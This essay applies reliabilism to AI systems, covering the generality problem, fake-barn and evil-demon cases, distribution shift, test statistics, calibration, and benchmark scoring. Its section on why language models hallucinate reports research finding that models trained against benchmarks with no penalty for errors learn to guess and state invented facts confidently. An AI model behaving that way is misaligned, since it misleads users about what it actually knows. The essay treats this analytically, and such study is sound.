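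For the flash picture, people would probably say that the program recognised the building. That description suggests using its overall rate of 92.8 per cent, but leaves out its poor record at night. Goldman raised a similar problem with Olsson. Seeing someone is reliable, seeing someone partly hidden is not, and seeing someone whose body is partly hidden but whose face is in full view is reliable again.

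Olsson's eventual rule, which Lyons quotes, is to use the broadest category that gets the same verdict, reliable or unreliable, as the narrowest one. With a threshold of 85 per cent, the flash category and the category of all photographs are both reliable, so the flash picture counts as a case of labelling a photograph. A night picture without flash falls in an unreliable category, and the broadest such category is night photographs, at 55 per cent. Both verdicts are sensible, but they depend on not dividing the categories any further than by whether flash was used. Lyons objects that without some limit on how narrow a category can be, the narrowest one contains only the single case, and the rule makes a belief justified if and only if it is true.

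Lyons also doubts that such studies address the right question. They may explain how people judge what is justified, but that need not settle what is justified. For example, someone who did not know about the night pictures would call the classifier reliable and would be wrong about hundreds of those pictures.

### Can a judge do without an exact type?

Some reliabilists answer that their rivals have the same problem. Comesaña argues that everyone has to explain what it is to base a belief on evidence, and that any such explanation faces a version of the problem. The philosopher Michael Bishop notes that people can reflect that a belief came from a reliable kind of reasoning and treat that as a reason to hold it. He argues that any plausible theory must allow such reflection to justify a belief, and must therefore explain why that kind of reasoning is the relevant one. Conee (2013), in *The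 specificity of the generality problem*, replies that Bishop's examples do not create this need for every theory. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that theories based on evidence face no parallel problem. Even if Bishop is right, reliabilists still have to solve the problem, and anyone judging the flash picture still has to choose a success rate.

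Goldman gives a more practical reply. He doubts that a judge must identify a unique type of process. In his example, Henry watches his friend Geraldine shoot baskets, and she sinks more than 80 per cent of her shots. Her success depends on her grip, where she looks and the angle she chooses. Henry couldn't describe her technique in any detail, but he can see that she uses roughly the same one each time and that it works, so he can justifiably call it reliable.

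This seems right for ordinary shots. It helps less if Geraldine tries one with her left hand, because Henry must then decide whether her record applies to it. Flash pictures raise the same problem, because they are only 2 per cent of the classifier's photographs and its overall success rate may not apply to them. Goldman's reply shows that a judge doesn't need a full description of the process, but the judge still has to notice when a case differs from those used to calculate the success rate.

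### When every step is open to inspection

Engineers can read every weight in a trained network and repeat every calculation, but even complete knowledge of a token process doesn't settle which of its many types to use. Conee and Feldman give the example of someone boiling a pot of water at sea level. This is a case of boiling water at that pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid, and physicists recognise all three types. Similarly, a full printout of the network's calculations would not show whether to group the flash picture with night pictures or with bright ones.

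Access to the network allows better experiments. Engineers can darken a daytime picture step by step and see how the scores change, which tests whether brightness is a parameter. They can also apply Lyons's test of damage directly, by switching off some units. If this ruined the labels on night pictures but not on daytime ones, one could argue that the network had learned two algorithms, even though the same program runs both.

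The judge has more to specify for a language model, starting with its weights. A developer can replace the weights without changing the product's name, and a success rate measured on the old weights then describes a different process. The judge also needs to specify any tools the model used. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might produce 408 in a single step, write out the working, or call a calculator. Like Lyons's three ways of multiplying, these are different algorithms that give the same answer. The description should match the method the model actually used, so a record of its tool calls is better evidence than a list of the tools available to it.

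Sampling settings control how often the model picks a less probable next piece of text. They affect answers on every subject, so they are good candidates for parameters. Standing instructions in the prompt, such as an order to reason before answering, can also affect answers to almost any question and belong in the type, while the question itself is the input. If a judge defined the type by its exact subject, "naming the capital of Italy" would be as suspect as "multiplying 2 by 2". It would be better to look for something general behind the success, such as how often the training text stated facts of that kind. A judge could also keep the type broad and narrow the conditions instead, by counting successes only over similar questions.

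Some of these choices rest on principle. The type should include whatever changes the algorithm and any general variable that tests show to affect it. It should exclude features identifiable only by knowing the right answer, and the judge should fix the type before seeing whether the answer was right. Other choices are conventions. Brightness varies continuously, so perhaps no two pictures share exactly the same value, and Lyons suggests that one could group values into ranges. The network does not determine where one range should end, how small an effect a judge may ignore, or whether two versions with almost identical weights count as one model. Judges can reasonably differ on these points as long as they state their choices. For the flash picture, the right figure is 90 per cent if tests show that the lighting explains that figure. For a photograph drawn at random from the 10,000 by someone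 who knows nothing else about it, the right figure is 92.8 per cent.

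## Choosing the conditions in which the process is judged

Henry is driving through the countryside when he points to a building and says, "That's a barn." He is right, and his eyesight is good, but the district is full of façades that look just like barns from the road, and Henry happens to have pointed to a real one. Goldman published this case in 1976, and most people who hear it say that Henry does not know the building is a barn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a crucial counterexample to Goldman's own causal theory, since the real barn caused Henry's belief.

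Henry uses the same type of process, recognising a barn by sight, wherever he drives. How often it succeeds depends on the place, and Brandom observed that the verdict changes as the boundary of that place is widened. Suppose the field in front of Henry contains one barn and no façades. The county contains 100 buildings that look like barns, of which 90 are façades. The whole country contains 10,000 such buildings, with no façades outside this county. Henry is then 100 per cent reliable in the field, 10 per cent in the county and 99.1 per cent in the country.

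The range of evaluation is the set of cases over which a judge works out reliability, and facts about Henry and the barn don't determine what it should be. Zalabardo replies to Brandom that this problem does not harm a theory that treats knowledge as tracking the truth, if the theory defines tracking by conditional probabilities. But anyone who wants to put a number on Henry's reliability still has to choose a range, because the probability that he says "barn" when the building is not a barn depends on how many of the other buildings in the range are façades.

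### Athena and Fortuna

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, argue for a very wide range of conditions. They imagine a region of fake barns in which every yellow building is a real barn and every façade is some other colour. Athena has years of experience with barns but doesn't know the façades exist, so she mistakes many of them for barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and because it was yellow, she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. Fortuna is always right in this region and Athena is often wrong, yet only Athena's beliefs seem justified.

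Henderson and Horgan conclude that justification requires "transglobal" reliability, meaning reliability across a wide range of environments in which someone could have experiences like ours. Athena's way of recognising barns would work in many of these environments, and Fortuna's in few.

Peter Graham answered in 2014 that this standard is too strict. Some birds recognise their mates by beak colour alone. This method works where those birds live and would fail in many other possible environments, but it still seems a good way for them to form beliefs. Graham thinks Fortuna's method falls short because it is reliable by accident. It would keep working as long as she stayed in the region, but only because the first barn she saw happened to be the colour that distinguishes barns there. Long experience of barns shaped Athena's method, so its reliability in normal conditions is not an accident.

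A network trained only on pictures from this region might well come to rely on yellow, since doing so would lower the loss. It would use Fortuna's rule, but its history would be more like the bird's, because training would have strengthened the rule for working on thousands of pictures. By Graham's standard, its success in the region would be no accident, even if it labelled every yellow garage elsewhere a barn. A process can therefore be reliable over quite a narrow range without its reliability being a matter of luck.

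### The new evil demon

Stewart Cohen devised a harder case for reliabilism, which he first published with Keith Lehrer in 1983. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* presents it through two women, Norma and Vicki. Norma walks round a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, in another possible world, is Norma's psychological duplicate, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds her experiences that match Norma's. When each believes, on the basis of the same experience, that there is a tree in front of her, Norma is right and Vicki is wrong, as she is about nearly everything around her.

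According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, many people are convinced that someone like Vicki knows nothing but is no less justified than her counterpart. If they are right, a belief can be justified even when the process that produced it is hopelessly unreliable in the believer's environment. The internalists John Pollock and Joseph Cruz concluded that reliability has nothing to do with justification.

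Reliabilists can reply that the objection relies on measuring reliability in the wrong world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Juan Comesaña's 2002 proposal that "Vicki is justified" has two readings. It can mean that her process is reliable in the speaker's world, which is true if we say it, or in her own world, which is false. *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* objects that defenders of this theory must still explain how the language produces the two readings, because otherwise the theory becomes the claim that there are two concepts of justification.

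Another problem comes from an example that Goldman credits to Cohen, in which aliens detect distant events through clairvoyance waves, much as people detect objects by light. Their beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance is not reliable in our world. On the second of Comesaña's readings, they are justified, which is the right answer. But Graham then puts one of the aliens in a vat. Its clairvoyance is unreliable both in our world and in its own, so its beliefs aren't justified on either reading, yet it seems to be in just the same position as Vicki.

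Jarrett Leplin and Graham instead judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions. For Leplin, a method is reliable if it would never produce or sustain false beliefs in conditions "typical or characteristic of situations in which the method is applicable". Graham requires only a high share of true beliefs, and defines the normal conditions for perception as those in which it acquired the function of producing true beliefs. Vicki's perception is reliable in those conditions even though she is not in them. The table compares the choices.

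| Where the judge measures reliability | Vicki in the vat | Clairvoyant alien at home | Clairvoyant alien in a vat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The believer's own world | Not justified | Justified | Not justified |
| Our world | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Normal conditions for the process | Justified | Justified | Justified |

The last row matches what most people say about these three cases, but its verdicts depend on the believers' histories. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, considers a victim whose ancestors all lived in the demon's world too. Their perception never tracked anything, so on Graham's account her perception has no normal conditions in which it is reliable, and her beliefs are not justified. Graham accepts this consequence, but anyone who thinks Vicki is justified simply because of how things look to her will reject it.

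Graham also asks why reliability in a park should justify a belief formed in a vat. The Scottish banknotes in his wallet would buy coffee in Scotland, but that does not give them any value in a New Jersey café. He answers by dividing justification into grades. A belief has the lowest grade if it comes from a perceptual system that has the function of reliably producing true beliefs and is working as it should. The next grade also requires normal conditions. Vicki's perception is like a car on a garage lift, which may be in perfect working order although it cannot take anyone anywhere.

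Other reliabilists, including Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor, deny that Vicki is justified, though they usually grant that her beliefs are rational. Timothy Williamson, who is not a reliabilist, calls such beliefs blameless. Beddor illustrates the idea with a driver whose speedometer has just broken without any sign of it, and shows 59 miles an hour when the car is doing 61 in a 60 zone. The driver has broken the limit but has a good excuse. Beddor doubts that calling Vicki's beliefs blameless is enough. It would be odd for someone in her position to disbelieve in the tree or suspend judgement, so she seems to be believing as she should. There is also little independent evidence that people confuse being justified with being blameless.

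Graham's grades narrow this dispute. Both sides agree that Vicki's perception is a poor guide to the truth in the vat, but disagree about whether its working properly is enough for a kind of justification. For practical purposes, a judge should report both whether a system is working properly and whether working properly leads to the truth in the conditions it is in.

### Is the demon's world a distribution shift?

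In *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine*, Ammann compares the demon's world to a distribution shift. Human perception works in our world but fails in the demon's because the two are so different, just as a trained network may fail on cases unlike its training data. Ammann concludes that the comparison vindicates reliabilism because it makes the failure unsurprising.

The comparison explains why the process fails, which Cohen's objection already assumed, but it does not explain why the victim still seems justified. Suppose a network trained on clear photographs is used in a foggy town and gets most of its labels wrong. An engineer might say that the network is running exactly as designed, but few people would call its labels in the fog as well founded as its labels for clear photographs. Someone who takes the comparison seriously should therefore lean towards denying that Vicki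 is justified, or giving her only Graham's lowest grade.

The kind of shift also matters. If *x* is an input and *y* is the correct answer, the distribution of cases is

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x).

In the foggy town P(x) has changed, because the pictures look different. Engineers could notice this without knowing any correct labels. In the demon's world P(x) is the same as before, because Vicki has the same experiences as Norma. Only P(y | x) has changed, so an experience of a tree no longer indicates that a tree is there. No check on her experiences could reveal this. That helps explain why nobody would blame her, but people who deny that she is justified already agree that she is blameless.

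### Classifiers that are reliable only in places

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argued in 2022 that reliabilists must judge trained systems over a limited range of conditions, even in the ordinary world, where there are no deceiving demons. In his example, a user who cannot see a picture believes it contains a dog after reading so on a screen. The designers have tested the system and found it right more than 90 per cent of the time. Buijsman thinks users can clearly gain justified beliefs this way. Similar software helps cars to drive fairly well on highways, and a simple model can beat people at predicting the prices of the kinds of house it learned from. But nearly every such system is unreliable when judged over all possible inputs. If reliability justifies the user's belief, it must therefore be reliability over some smaller set of inputs.

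The full set of possible pictures is no use for judging an image classifier. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. Almost all of them look like static, and a network that must choose between "dog" and "barn" will be wrong about all of those.

Buijsman points out that networks fail on realistic pictures as well as on static, so excluding static would not remove all the errors. A network labelled a yellow bus "ostrich" after changes to the picture that were too small to matter to a person. A network also labelled an unaltered photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana". In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested a network on vehicles in many poses. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter perfectly in their usual positions, but it labelled an overturned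 bus a snowplough and a scooter doing a wheelie a parachute. It misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses.

That figure gives an overturned bus as much weight as one driving along the road. Weighting each pose by how often it occurs in traffic would make the network look far better, so a reliabilist might judge a system on the inputs it typically receives. In reply, Buijsman cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Accuracy was about 99 per cent for white men but as low as 65.3 per cent for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results, when guessing would give about 50. If a system received equal numbers of faces from these two groups, its typical accuracy would be about 82 per cent, which is far from its accuracy for either group.

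Instead of narrowing the range of conditions, a judge could try to narrow the type of process. Buijsman answers that the user does the same thing every time, reading the label and believing it, so most rules for choosing a type give a single broad one. This is convincing for the user's belief. For the network's own label, however, the type may include pose or brightness, as it would on Lyons's account. A judge can then reach much the same figure by narrowing either the type or the range.

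These results all come from networks of the 2010s, and later networks have done much better on some similar tests. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with captions, scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the same as an older network called ResNet-101. On a set of naturally misleading photographs, CLIP scored 77.1 per cent and ResNet-101 only 2.7. Part of the gap arose because researchers had built the set from pictures that a close relative of ResNet-101 got wrong. Still, two networks with the same score on a standard test can be reliable over very different ranges of images. The 97 per cent failure rate is therefore weak evidence about a vision model released in 2026, which would itself have to be tested on unusual poses.

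### What counts as normal for a machine

Graham's normal conditions seem a natural way to set the range, since training gives a classifier something like a function. The normal conditions would then be those that resemble the training data. Buijsman objects that training data often leave out normal cases. A few pieces of black and white tape on a stop sign led one network to read it as a speed-limit sign. If a collection of faces contains mostly white men, people fault the collection rather than call everyone else's face abnormal.

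The designers' intentions are also a poor guide to choosing the conditions. Designers may hope that a system will work far more widely than it does. They may also underestimate it, as with the language model GPT-3, which handled many tasks that its developers had not expected. It would be strange if users could not gain justified beliefs from it on those tasks just because nobody had planned for them. The everyday sense of "normal" doesn't pick out the right conditions either, because most faces are normal in that sense and the face-analysis systems were reliable on only some of them.

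Buijsman's own rule starts from the case at hand and limits the range in two ways:

- The system's answer, or the correct answer, must be similar in content to the actual answer.
- The input must be similar to the actual input, allowing only plausible changes.

The system's reliability over this range must also not be an accident. The range has to be reasonably large, and the judge must not choose it by looking for cases where the system succeeds. These requirements rule out adding two numbers as a way of multiplying them, even though it gives the right answer for 2 × 2.

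The range for a white man's face consists mainly of similar faces, so the label is justified, while the range for a darker-skinned woman's face consists of faces on which the system often fails. The rule also works for Fortuna, because painting a barn another colour is a small change and her method would then fail. Athena loses her justification only if the region of fake barns is large and varied enough to fill the whole range. Buijsman suspects that justification needs a wider range than knowledge does, which would fit Henry, who seems justified in his belief although he doesn't know.

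The rule needs a measure of similarity. One that Buijsman cites, for inputs made up of several variables, is

dist(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ,

where the sum runs over the variables *k*, and MADₖ is the median distance of people's values for *k* from the middle value. Dividing by it stops income from swamping age merely because incomes are bigger numbers. If two loan applicants differ by 10 years and 5,000 dollars, and the MADs are 10 years and 20,000 dollars, the distance between them is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

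This measure works much less well for pictures. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of its numbers without changing anything that anyone cares about, while the alteration that made a classifier label a bus an ostrich was tiny. A judge therefore has to decide which features make two pictures alike. In the face example, people may choose skin colour and sex because they have already seen accuracy vary with them, but the rule forbids choosing a range by its success rate. The judge can reduce this problem by using one set of pictures to learn which features matter, then fixing the range before looking at results on another set.

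The first limit is doubtful for a different reason. Suppose that among pictures similar to the one at hand, a network labels 50 as hammers, 45 of them correctly, and gives other labels to 30 that do show hammers. Buijsman's rule counts all 80 pictures, because the correct answer for those 30 was "hammer", so the network's reliability is 45 out of 80, or about 56 per cent. But a user who reads the label "hammer" wants to know how often that label is right, which is 90 per cent of the time. The missed hammers show a weakness in the network, but they give the user little reason to distrust this label.

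Internalists will object to the whole approach because it allows two users to read the same word on the same screen when only one has a justified belief, and the difference depends on a face that neither can see. Externalists can accept this. But the rule doesn't set the size of the range, which is a problem even for them, because two careful judges could still disagree about a face that lies between the groups.

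### When the world changes

A range of evaluation covers times as well as places, so a judge must choose which times to count. Matthew Frise called this the temporality problem in 2018. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of weather forecasts, which are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago. When someone believes today's forecast, a judge could count the success of forecasts today, in recent months, or at all times up to now. Reliabilists have paid this question little attention. The encyclopedia suggests that people may largely agree on which times are relevant, as they do on how to name processes, but that needs to be tested.

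The choice matters most when the world changes suddenly. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, shoppers bought far more hand gel and face masks, and systems that predicted demand from earlier purchases became highly inaccurate. Fraud detectors had treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but many honest customers were now making them. Engineers call this concept drift. As in the demon's world, P(y | x) had changed, so the same purchase was now less likely to be fraudulent. Unlike Vicki, the companies could have noticed that something was wrong, because the number of unusual purchases had also risen.

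Suppose a fraud detector is right 98 per cent of the time for 24 months and 60 per cent of the time in the 25th. If it handles the same number of purchases each month, its accuracy over all 25 months is still 96.5 per cent. That figure is no use for judging an alert in the 25th month. The accuracy for that month alone is a better guide, although a very short period may contain too few cases to give a stable figure. The early alerts remain justified despite the later failure, because the detector was reliable when it produced them.

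A language model has the same problem whenever it answers from its weights alone. Suppose it correctly names 95 per cent of the mayors in a region when its training data end, and 15 per cent of the posts change hands each year. Two years later, if the changes are independent of the model's errors and no former mayor returns, it will be right about roughly

0.95 × 0.85² ≈ 69 per cent

of them. Its answers about national capitals would hardly have changed in that time. A judge should therefore use the date on which the model answers, and work out its reliability separately for facts that change at different speeds.

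## Measuring reliability

The 69 per cent figure for the mayors came from arithmetic and a few assumptions. To check it, someone would have to ask the model about actual mayors and count the true answers, which would give only the frequency of true answers among the questions asked. A judge usually wants to know the model's propensity to answer truly, which also covers questions nobody has asked, so the judge has to infer it from a sample.

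A reliabilist must also say how high the rate has to be. Goldman left this vague because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the notion of justification is itself vague. Defining "tall" as at least 180 centimetres would be more precise than the word's ordinary meaning, and a theory that set the threshold for justification at exactly 87 per cent would have the same fault. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to pick a threshold, but should present it as a choice.

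### Can an unreliable ability produce knowledge?

Goldman was at least sure that the rate must be well above one half. Turri, in *A New Paradigm for Epistemology*, denies that knowledge requires this. Toddlers of about twelve months fall over constantly, yet many of their first steps are achievements that show a growing ability to walk. Hockey players fail in about nine in ten attempts to score, but their goals still show skill. Knowledge is an achievement too, so an unreliable ability should be able to produce it, unless someone can explain why knowledge should be different. Turri calls this view abilism. It also explains Goldman's contrast between good and bad causes of belief, since perception and memory are abilities to detect or retain truths, while guesswork and wishful thinking are not.

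Turri also ran nine experiments, with 1,262 participants, to test whether people's judgements about what someone knows depend on how reliable that person's beliefs are. In the first, a man called Alvin has his eyesight tested and reads the result. One group was told that about 10 per cent of his visual beliefs are true, and another that about 90 per cent are. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, whether Alvin knows the figure he has just read. The averages were 4.86 and 5.27, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the nine experiments, people attributed knowledge at similar rates to believers who were right 10 per cent and 90 per cent of the time.

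A reliabilist can answer the first experiment by appealing to the generality problem. Alvin learned the figure by reading a printed number, and participants may well have assumed that he reads much better than he sees in general. In the second experiment, Turri asked whether most of Alvin's visual beliefs are true, but not how well he reads. Reliabilists could also dismiss what ordinary people say about knowledge, but they would then lose some of their own evidence, because Goldman and others have cited ordinary judgements in support of reliabilism.

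The argument from achievements needs a different answer. A hockey goal counts however many other shots missed, but people have to act on a belief before they can tell whether it is true. Someone who asks for directions from a person who is right one time in ten will usually get lost, because they can't tell the one good answer from the nine bad ones. The philosopher Edward Craig held that we have the concept of knowledge largely to pick out good informants. If he is right, there is a reason for knowledge to require more reliability than goals do. Turri could reply that this settles whom to trust, but not what they know.

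Someone who accepts abilism can still treat a success rate as evidence of ability, but has to compare it with chance. A botanist who picks the right plant from 1,000 candidates 10 per cent of the time does a hundred times better than someone guessing at random, though hardly anyone should act on the botanist's word alone.

### From a test score to an estimate

Suppose a tester draws 400 questions at random from the chosen range and a model gets 380 right. The best estimate of its reliability is 95 per cent. Another 400 questions would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores vary. With a success rate *p* and *n* questions, it is

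√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.011.

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, from about 93 to 97 per cent. If many testers each drew their own 400 questions and worked out an interval this way, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true rate.

The model therefore passes if justification requires a rate of 90 per cent, but the test doesn't settle whether it passes at 95. Halving the width of the interval would take 1,600 questions. The formula is unreliable when the observed rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent, so other methods are needed there. A model that gets all 400 questions right could still have an error rate of up to about 0.75 per cent. For a method that someone has used once, successfully, the interval runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent, so one success is almost no evidence of how reliable the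 method is.

The interval is also valid only if the questions are independent. If the 400 were 100 questions in four wordings each, and the model always got all four right or all four wrong, the interval would widen to about 91 to 99 per cent. The interval also applies only to cases like those in the test. If someone tests the building classifier only on daytime photographs, adding thousands more will narrow the interval but won't show how accurate the classifier is on photographs taken at night.

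An average over many questions also doesn't show how consistently a model answers each one. A model with a 97 per cent chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt has the same average as a model that always gets the same 97 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong. But over four attempts at every question, the first model gets all four right on about 89 per cent of questions, and the second on 97 per cent.

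In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of 18 models with 544 easy questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right, but they averaged 85.8 per cent when a family counted only if the model was right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The top score on this stricter measure was 92.4 per cent, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had failed it at least once in four attempts.

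### Which mistakes matter

Even an exact success rate can mislead. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and that a detector gives the right answer for 95 per cent of those who have it and 95 per cent of those who don't. For 10,000 patients the results would be:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says yes | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Detector says no | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
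| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector is right 95 per cent of the time, but only 95 of its 590 "yes" results, about 16 per cent, are correct. Even with a low error rate, false positives outnumber correct detections because far more people are healthy than ill. A useless detector that always gave "no" would be right more often, 99 per cent of the time.

Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, argues that the standard definition of reliability, a high share of true beliefs over false ones, is ambiguous between four measures that statisticians keep apart:

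| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | True "yes" answers ÷ all "yes" answers | 16.1% |
| Negative predictive value | True "no" answers ÷ all "no" answers | 99.95% |
| Recall | True "yes" answers ÷ all cases that have the feature | 95% |
| Specificity | True "no" answers ÷ all cases that lack the feature | 95% |

Which of these measures matters depends on what someone is trying to know. A collector who wants to be sure a painting is a Picasso before buying it needs a method with high precision, even if it misses other Picassos. A collector who wants to buy every Picasso also needs high recall. Someone who deletes emails after judging them unimportant needs a high negative predictive value. Palermos thinks epistemologists have mostly had precision in mind because they ask what it takes to know that something is so. People also speak of knowing most or all things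 of some kind, such as David Lynch's films, and Palermos argues that a reliabilist cannot reduce this to knowing that something is so.

A critic might object that recall has no bearing on whether any one belief is well founded. The five patients the detector missed, like the missed hammers, do not make its "yes" about another patient any worse. But this supports Palermos's main point, since the critic is also choosing a measure to suit a purpose. We need precision to judge whether a system knows that this patient is ill, and recall as well to judge whether it knows which patients are ill.

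Precision also depends more on the range of evaluation than the other measures in the detector example do. If half the patients had the disease, the detector would still have a recall and specificity of 95 per cent, but its precision would rise from 16 to 95 per cent. A manufacturer that tests a detector on equal numbers of sick and healthy people can therefore report a much higher precision than the detector would have in a hospital where few patients have the disease.

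The example also raises a problem for some ways of choosing a process type. Lyons excludes the content of a belief from the type, and "ill" and "healthy" look like differences of content. On that approach, a false alarm seems to come from a process that is 95 per cent reliable, although five in six alarms are false. Comesaña types processes by evidence, which gives a more useful figure of 16 per cent for someone whose only evidence is the detector's "yes". That is still far above the patient's initial 1 per cent chance of having the disease, so the alarm is a good reason for a second test. If a second detector were equally good and its errors were independent of the first's, about 78 per cent of patients with two "yes" answers would have the disease.

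### What learning theory can guarantee

A test measures how reliable a finished rule is, such as a trained classifier, while learning theory studies the process that chose the rule from data. In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni connected learning theory to the problem of induction, which is how past cases can support conclusions about new ones. They treated it as a problem about the reliability of methods for learning from data. Reliabilists can use the theory because its results concern how often a method succeeds, whether or not the learner can give reasons for trusting it.

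The simplest result concerns a learner that has N rules to choose from and picks one that makes no mistakes on *m* examples. It shows how many examples are enough to make a bad choice unlikely:

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a given bad rule gets one random example right is less than 1 − ε.
2. The chance that it gets all *m* independent examples right is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
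3. There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets through is less than N × e^(−εm).
4. To keep that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε.

With N = 2²⁰ rules (about a million), ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the number of examples *m* must be at least (13.86 + 4.61) ÷ 0.05, which rounds up to 370. If many learners each received their own 370 examples, at least 99 per cent of them would choose a rule that errs on at most 5 per cent of new cases. The 99 per cent describes the learning method and the 5 per cent describes the rule, so neither is the probability that a particular label is correct.

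Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples. But a network with a million weights, each stored in 16 binary digits, could represent up to 2^16,000,000 rules, and the formula would require about 222 million examples. Large networks often do well on new data after training on far fewer, so this bound does not explain their success. Engineers instead rely on tests with examples held out from training. The formula also applies to these tests. If a tester fixes one rule before looking at the test data, N is 1, and 93 examples without an error are enough for the same guarantee. If the tester tries 1,000 versions of a network and reports the best, N is 1,000 and the required number rises to 231.

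The proof holds for any source of examples, but it assumes that the training examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same source. In Fortuna's district, where all yellow buildings are barns, a learner could see 370 buildings, settle on "yellow means barn" and have the full guarantee, but it would not cover buildings outside the district.

### Calibration and declining to answer

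A success rate treats every answer alike, but a system may be surer of some answers than of others. To check calibration, a tester groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share it got right. Suppose that a model answers 600 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 510 right, which is 85 per cent, and answers 400 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 240 right, which is exactly 60 per cent. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by the size of its group:

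0.6 × |0.85 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.03.

A model can be well calibrated but unreliable. One that gets 30 per cent of questions right and always reports a confidence of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but it is a poor source of facts. Calibration is useful because it lets a system, or its user, discard the weak answers. If the model in the earlier example answers only when its confidence is 0.9, its success rate rises from 75 to 85 per cent, but it leaves 400 questions unanswered. Whether a model can recognise its own limits is a separate question, which bears on defeaters.

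Whether declining pays depends on the marking scheme. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a probability *p* of being right expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so answering pays whenever

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. If the penalty is one point, it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the penalty is nine points, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

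### Why language models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, uses this arithmetic to explain why language models invent facts. One part of the argument covers the first stage of training, on text, and the other covers what comes after.

The first part of Kalai and colleagues' argument compares producing true statements with telling true statements from false ones, which looks easier. A model that gave nearly all its probability to true statements could also sort statements, by treating those with a high probability as true. So where no method can sort well, a model that fits its training text and always answers must make errors. Its error rate must be at least roughly twice the sorting error rate, minus some correction terms. Birthdays are the standard example, because nothing else about a person reveals the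 date. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text sets a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least about 20 per cent wrong, even if the text contained no errors.

A finished system could avoid such errors by saying "I don't know". The second part of the paper explains why models so often guess. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so *c* is zero and a guess can only help the score. A guessed birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore end up with models that guess. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, published an example alongside the paper in which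 the model with the higher accuracy also made almost three times as many errors. On one set of factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong and declined 1 per cent, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong and declined 52 per cent.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains evidence that later training can harm calibration. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 after the first stage of training to 0.074 after the later stages. This fits the argument but does not prove that scoring was the cause, since later training changes many things at once. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above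 *t*. A reliabilist could see this as setting the threshold for outright belief in advance and grading the model by it.

### Factual questions in late 2026

Some tests already penalise errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for declining. An August 2026 version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

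The table uses these figures to work out what three Anthropic models did with the whole set of questions. The results for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are those Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September, and the results for Claude Fable 5.2 come from its revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right ÷ (right + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
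| Claude Fable 5, original test | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original test | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised test | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 87% |

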